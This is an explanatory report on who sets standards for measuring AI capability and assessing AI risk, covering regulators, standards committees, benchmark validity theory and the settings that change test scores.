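# Standards for measuring AI capability and assessing AI risk: who sets them and how they are validated

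## What a standard is, and who writes standards for AI tests

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. Developers test their own models, and government institutes, universities and specialist testing firms also test some of them. A standard is a written, agreed way of doing or describing something that many parties use repeatedly, such as how to run a test, report a score, or decide whether a model needs more protection before release. Most standards for AI tests are only a few years old, several are still drafts, and many are voluntary.

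The results usually reach the public as short claims. A developer might announce that its new model scores 80% on a biology test and that its risk is low. Before a second party can agree with either half of that sentence, the two have to settle a good deal:

- which questions the test contains, and what ability they stand for
- what the model had to work with (a search tool, one attempt or ten, a minute of computation or a day)
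- who or what graded the answers, and by which rule
- whether the model met the questions, or their answers, during training
- how far 80% on the test carries over to work outside it
- which harm "risk" refers to, who would cause it, and over what period
- which safeguards the developer took for granted
- where "low" ends, and who drew that line

When the UK government opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023, one reason it gave, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Three years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. So in Britain at least, a developer that calls a risk low has no official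 threshold to compare it with.

### Capability, risk, reliability and validity

Capability means what a model can do under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because a model that fails a programming task in one attempt may finish it when it can run its code and try again. Capability differs from tendency, which is what a model does when it could act in more than one way. For example, a model may be able to write a working computer virus but refuse every request for one.

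A benchmark, the usual tool for measuring capability, is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluation is the wider activity, which also includes the procedure and the interpretation of the score.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If one accident has a yearly chance of one in ten and would kill ten people, and another has a yearly chance of one in a thousand and would kill ten thousand, the first causes one expected death a year and the second causes ten. The second is the lower risk if judged by likelihood, but the higher risk if judged by expected deaths. For the gravest harms that people fear from AI, there is no record of past frequencies to use in this calculation, so assessors mostly reason from what the model can do, who might use it and what obstacles they would face. They may rate a risk as low because the model can't help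 with an attack, or because it can but the developer trusts the safeguards around it. A prompt that defeats the safeguards would invalidate the rating only in the second case, so an outsider needs to know the reason for the rating as well as the rating itself.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If the biology model scores between 79% and 81% every time, the test is reliable. But if the model saw the answer key in training, its score reflects memory of the answers, and the test lacks construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, which testers call the construct because nobody can observe it directly. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. Even a sound test of textbook biology may provide little evidence about whether the model can help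 a person whose cell cultures keep dying.

### Six kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different purposes, and mistaking one kind for another causes a lot of confusion about AI testing.

A benchmark can become a standard through use alone. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that an educated outsider with a search engine would usually get them wrong. Developers reported scores on it because their rivals did, and no committee had to approve it.

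A measurement procedure sets out how to run a test and interpret its results, whatever items the test contains. For example, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has drafted a procedure for evaluating uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from AI help. The draft, SP 2400-801, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, covers how a company that makes or uses AI should assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. An auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has these processes and follows them, but it does not show that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no pass mark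 for models.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which new safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes the policy, judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and can revise the text.

A code of practice is a set of commitments that several developers can sign. Developers can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act sets those duties and the penalties for breaching them. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but leaves others to write the protocols.

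In the biology model example, the 80% figure depends on a benchmark and a measurement procedure, while the "low" rating most likely comes from the developer's own safety framework. An ISO certificate would not support either one. The law can require the developer to evaluate the model, but the quality of that evaluation depends on measurement procedures that are still being drafted.

### Who the bodies are, and what they can require

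Of the bodies that write or apply these documents, only the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The others rely on persuasion, contracts or reputation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines.

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, is a measurement laboratory without regulatory powers. Companies follow its guidance by choice or because a contract or another agency requires it. Its centre for AI testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its official NIST page, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), and helps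 industry develop voluntary standards. It must also ensure US dominance of international AI standards, so it is an interested party in the committees where countries negotiate them.

The centre has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's tasks barely changed with the 2026 renaming. Apart from the switch from AI to SI, the current list of tasks matches almost word for word the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced CAISI. Anyone searching for the centre's publications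 needs all three names, since NIST keeps older items under the name in use when they were published.

The order also kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts or grants. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, the State Department extended the new term to emails and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. "SI" in a NIST document from late 2026 therefore means what "AI" meant that spring. It does not mean superintelligence in the older sense of a system far beyond human ability in nearly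 every field.

CAISSI is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and said it had no permanent head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The same article says the centre has stopped publishing its research. That seems too strong, since the uplift draft is out for comment, though Congress did ask in August why reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing.

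Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Cabinet Office. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it tests many leading models before release, by invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. If the institute judged the risk of the biology model to be high and the developer judged it low, the developer could still release the model. This may change. Smith (2026), in *Britain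 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a clause added in October to the government's proposals for a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In mid-November the committee still listed legal powers of access among the gaps.

Institutes of this kind also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in 2024 and formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first best-practice guidance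 in July 2026. The network cannot impose this guidance on developers, so the guidance matters mainly because the institutes that wrote it also run tests.

Formal standards come from committees at standards organisations. The international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It wrote ISO/IEC 42001. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Neither committee can require a company to adopt its standards, but a law or a customer's contract can.

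Two industry groups work faster and involve fewer parties. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes its members' shared views on how to test for severe risks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, builds benchmarks, including AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers across twelve categories of hazard. Both groups depend on companies choosing to take part.

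Some evaluators are independent, such as METR, a non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. An evaluator can refuse a job or publish a critical report, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show. By September 2026 several leading companies had promised outsiders a closer look at their operations, and more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, an evaluator working inside a company counts as independent only if no frontier AI company owns or governs it, it has no other significant business with such companies, its pay does not depend on its findings, and it keeps full editorial control. The signatories ask for these conditions, but no body enforces them.

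Developers have the most practical power. They hold the models, run many of the tests, write the safety frameworks and, unless a law restricts them, decide whether to release the models.

### How formal committees reach agreement

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee must try to reconcile a serious objection before a majority can override it.

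The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom, and each has one vote. Companies and researchers take part through these bodies. A new standard starts as a proposal, and members normally vote on it within twelve weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a commitment from several countries, usually four or five, to supply experts. Those experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a version for at least eight weeks of comment and works through the replies. National bodies next vote on the draft in a twelve-week ballot called the enquiry. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the text changes in substance after that, there is a final eight-week ballot.

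Those periods add up to forty weeks of waiting for votes and comments, not counting drafting, translation, or a second round if a text fails. ISO puts the usual total at about three years. The European committee has also been slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and they were not ready in time. A company can release a new model in less time than a single enquiry ballot takes. In one case from NIST's list of recent work, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than nine weeks later.

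This probably explains why the formal committees have made the most progress on subjects that change slowly, such as vocabulary and company management. A rule that a company must keep records of its tests will outlast several generations of models, whereas a detailed procedure for testing one generation might be out of date before the final ballot. NIST can move faster because it publishes a draft, collects comments and then decides for itself what to change. The drawback is that nobody else has agreed to the result. Anyone, including a developer in Paris, may comment on the uplift draft until February, but neither the developer nor the French standards body has a vote on the final text.

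## Deciding what a capability test should measure

Before writing questions or running a model, an evaluator has to decide what the result will be used for, what ability the test should measure, and why success on its items would show that ability. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, written by three American professional associations, covers these decisions for tests of people. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI benchmarks. Researchers have proposed checklists and grading rubrics, but no developer has to use them.

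Suppose the biology test has 300 four-option multiple-choice questions that its author collected from university exams and textbooks. The model answers 80% of them correctly, and the author offers the score as a measure of "ability to assist laboratory work".

A laboratory manager and a biosecurity official might both want to test a model's laboratory advice, but for different purposes. The manager, who is considering buying the model for trained technicians, needs to know how often its advice is wrong. The official needs to know whether it could help a determined beginner get past problems that would otherwise end the project. Advice that is right one time in three would be useless to the manager but might still alarm the official, since a beginner can ask again. Test designers therefore need to decide what a test is for before they write its items. Calling the test an "evaluation" doesn't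 specify its purpose, because the word is used too broadly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of recommended practice, found it applied to anything from a narrow performance protocol to an assessment of systemic risk.

The next step is to define the capability. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates the loose everyday idea, the explicit definition, the instrument (items and scoring rule) and the individual measurements. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument, as the biology author did. An explicit definition might have been "given a written account of a failed cell-culture procedure, name the most likely cause and a correction that a person with one year's training can carry out". People could dispute that definition, but they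 could also compare the 300 questions with it, and they would find that few test this ability.

### Five kinds of validity evidence

A test has face validity if it appears, at first sight, to measure what it is meant to measure. Arithmetic word problems look like a test of arithmetic reasoning, and a biology test that asks about incubation temperatures and DNA primers looks like a test of laboratory work. The biology test has face validity for most readers, though perhaps less for people who have trained beginners in the lab.

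Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover all the important parts of the construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) said that a tester establishes it by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AI mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from an exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers had to keep the arithmetic manageable, so they picked numbers that are easy to handle. A good score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with awkward numbers.

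Helping in a laboratory includes planning experiments, calculating dilutions, spotting contamination in a photograph and working out why an experiment failed, but exam questions cover only recall and some calculation. Psychologists call this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the ability being tested affects the score. The biology test probably has this fault too, because a model can raise its score by guessing. With four options per question, a model that knew 73% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 80%, but it would have no list of options to guess from when working out why an experiment failed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both faults in trials with human participants.

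A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they do not agree closely with scores on tests of different constructs. To check either, an evaluator gives both tests to many models and computes the correlation between their scores, which runs from 1 (the two scores rise together in a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Anyone who claimed that BIG-Bench Hard measures reasoning as distinct from knowledge would have to explain why the correlation is so high. The correlation was 0.04 between HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. That looks like good evidence of discriminant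 validity for HumanEval, although the analysis included correlations based on as few as five models.

The biology test would very likely correlate with other science exams, which is convergent evidence that it measures knowledge of biology. But if the test is meant to measure the ability to help with laboratory work, the same correlation raises the suspicion that it measures exam knowledge rather than that ability.

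Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with the outcome the test's user cares about. Cronbach and Meehl's example is an employer who gives job applicants a test with wooden blocks, not because he cares about blocks but because the score may predict something he does care about. For AI, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines a firm that picks a model to fill in tax forms by its score on a reasoning benchmark. The firm should check that models with higher scores fill in the forms better. For the biology test, the outcome is whether people doing the lab work succeed more often with the model than without it. The test's author has no evidence on that.

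### What 445 benchmark papers reported

The biology author's omissions are common. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these and kept 522. In a check on 50 papers, it had kept eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept. Twenty-nine specialists then read the 522 and retained 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each of these, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the ability in question, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims.

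| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

About half of the definitions covered abilities with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. 12.3% of the papers took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them from such data.

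Only 23 of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about one in twenty, provide criterion evidence by comparing their results with a more realistic setting. The review's summary gives the figure as 31.2%, but its appendix shows that this consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

Some of the counts are also less reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and on average they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. They agreed in 80.5% of cases on whether a paper reported a human baseline, but in only 53.7% on whether it defined the ability it tested. Two people answering that yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree half the time, so the 78.2% in the table is a rough figure. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and developers often base their own claims about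 risk on such benchmarks.

From the review came a checklist for benchmark authors, with eight recommendations:

- Define the ability and its limits, and measure its parts separately.
- Measure only that ability, and test separately for other demands, such as a strict answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, including reworded versions of the same question.
- Say where reused items come from, and compare results with those on the original dataset.
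- Check whether models have met the items in training, and keep some items back.
- Report the number of items and the uncertainty of the scores, and compare models statistically.
- Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the ability, and discuss its limits.

Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Its developers had written new questions, defined what they were testing and repeated their runs. But they attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning without separating the two, and they did not analyse the errors. Models later did much worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid measure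 of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that interpreting the score as a measure of "logical reasoning" requires further argument.

Authors following the checklist must justify validity, but it doesn't specify how much further argument, or what kind, would be enough. Psychologists have disagreed about this for seventy years, and their three main answers would require quite different work from a benchmark author.

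### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed measure. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and, directly or through them, to things people can observe. A test gains support when its scores behave as the network predicts. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire could measure academic ambition just as well as proneness to anxiety. If the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, it becomes hard to argue that the questionnaire measures ambition.

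The account works only if the people who use the construct accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a result that supports the test for the second may count against it for the first. The biology test's author would therefore have to publish the network before the scores. The network might state that laboratory assistance should correlate strongly with skill at finding faults in protocols, less strongly with knowledge of history, and that it should predict how well people perform in the lab.

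Samuel Messick and, after him, Michael Kane placed validity elsewhere. For them it belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, and the same test may be valid for one use and invalid for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this view to machine learning and give it a compact form:

M ∧ A → I

Someone who wants to draw an inference from a measurement states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

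Their main example is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs on which the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many people took this as progress in image classification generally. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, as it did on several other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim that ImageNet error rates carry over to other images, but keep the claim that a model which ranks higher on ImageNet tends to rank higher elsewhere. The biology author would likewise have to check each assumption needed to get from "80%" to the manager's or official's decision, and drop those that the evidence doesn't support.

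In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that the idea of validity had become too complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish that. The biology test's author would have to identify something in the model that is the ability to assist laboratory work, then show that strengthening or weakening it changes the score.

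Sühr and colleagues also ask that tests written for people show measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the score, ξ the trait, y its level and g the group. A student who scores 80% on a university biology exam has probably spent time in a laboratory too, so a professor can infer more from the mark than the exam tests directly. The professor can't assume the same of a model, which may have got the same mark from text alone.

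### Do capability benchmarks need a network?

Freiesleben argues that benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning need Cronbach and Meehl's network account, largely by ruling out the alternatives. The causal account requires that the ability exist inside the model, which is hard to show. Messick and Kane say a lot about what people may do with a score but little about what it measures. A network gives the score a meaning without requiring anyone to prove that reasoning exists inside the model. Networks should also be easier to build for models than for people, because researchers can give one model hundreds of tests, whereas human volunteers get tired.

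He proposes that benchmark authors first draw the network, then write a benchmark for each narrow task in it, check whether the correlations among scores match the network, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported map of human mental abilities. In his illustration, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

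His objection to the causal account seems right for now. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and none for reasoning as a whole.

Two studies found strong correlations between benchmarks that ought to correlate weakly if they measure different capabilities. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them built to resemble paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single common factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

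Cronbach and Meehl's rule of thumb is that if a test correlates 0.40 with something its construct should be independent of, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to the construct. At a correlation of 0.79, the figure would be about 62%. But sound tests of reasoning and emotional intelligence might well fail Freiesleben's independence check simply because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything.

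Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. In Zhu's data, the main factor tracks release date. A usable network would therefore have to include size and date, as well as predictions for models that are alike in both. Statistical models of latent ability can adjust for size and date, but the results are not always conclusive. In Zhu's main analysis, the effect of removing the date trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

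A failed discriminant test doesn't prove that a benchmark is redundant. The four work-like benchmarks did not form a separate factor, but when Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven, a summary with several factors explained 80.8% of the variation, compared with 77.1% for a simple average. This is only slight evidence against redundancy, because the advantage reversed under a different family of prediction methods. Zhu asks authors to say which test their validity claim has passed, which seems a reasonable minimum.

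Sühr and colleagues raise a problem of circularity. The author of a hypothetical new benchmark, "IntelliBench", might defend it as a measure of intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks measure something else, perhaps the amount of computation used in training, the correlation is evidence against IntelliBench. Cronbach and Meehl's rules offer some protection, since they require a network to connect to observable facts, but a network made only of benchmark scores connects to little besides other benchmarks.

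It is also unclear why a theory of human abilities should fit a language model, and Freiesleben concedes that it may not. He would start there anyway, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they do for a colleague. He also cites studies in which models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. Either the tests or the theory could be at fault in such a conflict, and he would usually suspect the tests first. That is sensible given how little validation most benchmarks get, but researchers who can always blame the benchmark are unlikely ever to reject the theory.

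The argument still makes a good case for networks when the construct is abstract and has no agreed outcome to check it against, as with reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl called for construct validation where no criterion is entirely adequate, but "ability to assist laboratory work" has a fairly good criterion, which is whether people's experiments work. The test author's difficulty is mainly that this is expensive to observe. Freiesleben treats the accounts as complementary and expects Messick and Kane's to matter more once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. That has already happened in risk assessment, where developers use scores in deciding whether to release a model. A small network can therefore help to define the construct for the biology test, but most of the work is in justifying how the score is used.

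### How far the biology claim has to shrink

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric that an outside assessor could apply here, with three grades: reasonable, proceed with caution, and insufficient. To earn the top grade for construct validity, a study needs a precise definition, a design that captures the core of the construct, agreement with related measures, separation from neighbouring constructs, and some answer to rival explanations such as memorisation. The biology test meets none of these requirements as a measure of laboratory assistance, so "insufficient" is the only defensible grade. The score can still support some claims, and the argument-based method shows which ones. Each claim below needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

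| Claim about the model | Further evidence the claim needs | Does the author have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It answered 80% of these 300 questions | A correct answer key and a record of how the test ran | Yes, if both are available |
| It would answer about 80% of new questions of the same type | A representative sample of questions, absent from the training data | No: the questions came from public exams and books |
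| It knows textbook biology | Coverage of the whole field, and similar results without answer options | In part |
| It can diagnose problems in a laboratory | Accounts of real failures, free-form answers, and graders with bench experience | No |
| It helps people do laboratory work | A trial in which people work with and without the model | No |

An accurate label for the test would be "recognition of correct answers to textbook biology questions". With that label, the rubric might allow "proceed with caution" if the author checked for contamination and reran some questions without the answer options.

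The ImageNet solution, which is to keep the ranking of models and disregard their absolute scores, would help the manager, who has to choose between two models. It is less useful to the official, who needs to know whether a model gives enough help to be dangerous, because even the top-ranked model may not. A low score may be more useful to the official. Textbook knowledge is probably necessary but not sufficient for good laboratory advice, so a model that fails the questions after a serious attempt to get its best performance is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory.

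## Running a capability test by an agreed procedure

Two evaluators can give the same 300 biology questions to the same model and report very different scores without either making a mistake, because their procedures measure different things. One might allow a single attempt without tools and count every refusal as a wrong answer. The other might allow ten attempts and a calculator, and ask the developer to switch off the safeguards that cause refusals.

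NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, have each written a procedure for making and recording such choices. NIST's is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The network's July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, still refers readers to the draft for detail at almost every step.

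The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it may seem, because NIST's AI centre contributed to both. The centre hosted the December 2025 meeting where the network's members reached a preliminary consensus, and NIST (2026) noted that this consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including the draft.

### What the two documents leave out

AI 800-2 is about automated benchmark evaluations, in which software presents fixed items and grades the answers. It applies to language models and to agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST promised later guidance on other kinds of evaluation, and in November it published a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

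The network wrote for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its guidance stops before the interpretation of results and doesn't explain how to build a new test. It also leaves out:

- red-team testing, in which people or programs try to defeat a model's safeguards
- evaluations of agents, although many of the same practices apply to them
- assessments that need specialists to judge professional-level work
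- tests of a model's tendencies
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a kind of test that is still taking shape

These are large omissions, since much of the evidence about severe risks comes from tests of agents and trials with people. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. Cost is also a factor, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several experiments on whether a model can help a person with a scientific task and describes them as slow, expensive and hard to run at scale.

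Both documents also deal mainly with models, whereas customers use systems, which combine a model with instructions, filters and tools. AISI reported that the network's members agreed that systems need to be tested but had not settled how. Singapore AISI returned to the question in July in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), arguing that people encounter the features and risks of AI through systems.

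### Choosing items and wording the prompt

The network advises evaluators to survey existing benchmarks after defining the purpose and the construct. They should read some of the items, check how many there are and how hard they are, and consider whether they appeared in models' training data. A benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score 97% or all score 3%.

The mix of items can change a score substantially. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 recall questions right and 60% of 100 calculation questions, which makes 80% overall. An evaluator who drops the calculation questions to save money will report 90% for the same model. The network has not decided whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, so an evaluator who shortens one should at least say which items they removed.

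AISI prefers open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones, partly because a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others. But open answers are harder to grade. The network warns that automating the grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that a machine can score easily instead of the ability they set out to measure.

The prompt's instructions about answer format can also change the score. If the grading program looks for a single letter and the model writes "most likely the third option", the program marks a correct answer wrong. If that happened to one in twenty of the model's correct answers, its score would fall from 80% to 76%. A clearer instruction about format would recover the four points without any change in the model's ability in biology.

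### Settings that change the score

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Two other settings shorten the list. Top-k keeps only the k most likely candidates, and top-p keeps the fewest top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p.

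Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 60% and one wrong letter 40%. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely letter, so it is right every time, while at temperature one it is right six times in ten. If the probabilities are reversed, it is never right at temperature zero and right four times in ten at temperature one. Changing the temperature can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the questions. The network points out that even at temperature zero, outputs still vary between runs, for instance because of how a provider processes requests in batches.

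Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally costs more and improves performance, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. In the biology test, it would probably help more with dilution calculations than with recall.

The number of attempts can matter even more, depending on how the evaluator combines their results. The table compares three rules for doing this, assuming the attempts are independent.

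| Rule for scoring a question | Model that is right 30% of the time | Pure guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% | 25% |
| Right in more than half of five attempts | 16% | 10% |
| Right in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10) | 97% | 94% |

Pass@10 is useless for a four-option test, since a model that knew no biology would score 94% by guessing. It is useful when the user can recognise a correct answer among ten, as a programmer can by running each program. A beginner in a laboratory often can't, so even a biosecurity official who worries about repeated attempts should interpret a pass@10 score cautiously.

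Tools can also raise a score. A Python interpreter would let the model calculate dilutions exactly. A search engine might let it find the exam paper and its answers, so the network advises evaluators to disable internet access unless the task needs it.

With safeguards on, the test measures what an ordinary user would get. Suppose the model refuses 30 of the 300 biology questions, 24 of which it would have answered correctly. Its score falls from 80% to 72%, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals will underestimate the model's knowledge. Turning the safeguards off brings the score closer to what someone could get by stealing the model or defeating its protections. The network accepts either choice if the evaluator justifies it, and asks for a record of any attempt to bypass the safeguards and its effect.

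The company that runs the model can also affect its score. Several providers may offer the same model, but some store its internal numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation) or let it read less text at once. Software faults can also weaken it. The network suggests comparing results on a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five items with the developer's published scores. This would catch a model that produces nonsense, but little else. With five questions, an undamaged model that averages 80% would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time, while a damaged one that averages 60% would get at least four right about a third of the time. A comparison on a hundred or more questions would be far more informative.

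### Why grading must match when prompts need not

The network tells evaluators to use the same criteria, graders and rubrics (written marking guides) whenever they compare models. Otherwise, scores can differ because of the grading rather than the models' answers. Suppose two models both explain a failed cell culture with the words "probably mould". If one grader accepts this and another insists on "fungal contamination", the models get different marks for the same answer.

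It is more flexible about prompts and settings. To learn what each of two models can do, an evaluator needs to give each one a prompt that suits it. For example, one model may check its own calculation only when told to, while another may do so unasked. Without that instruction, a low score for the first model is weak evidence of what it can do. If the evaluator instead wants to know how the two models respond to one particular prompt, that prompt must stay constant.

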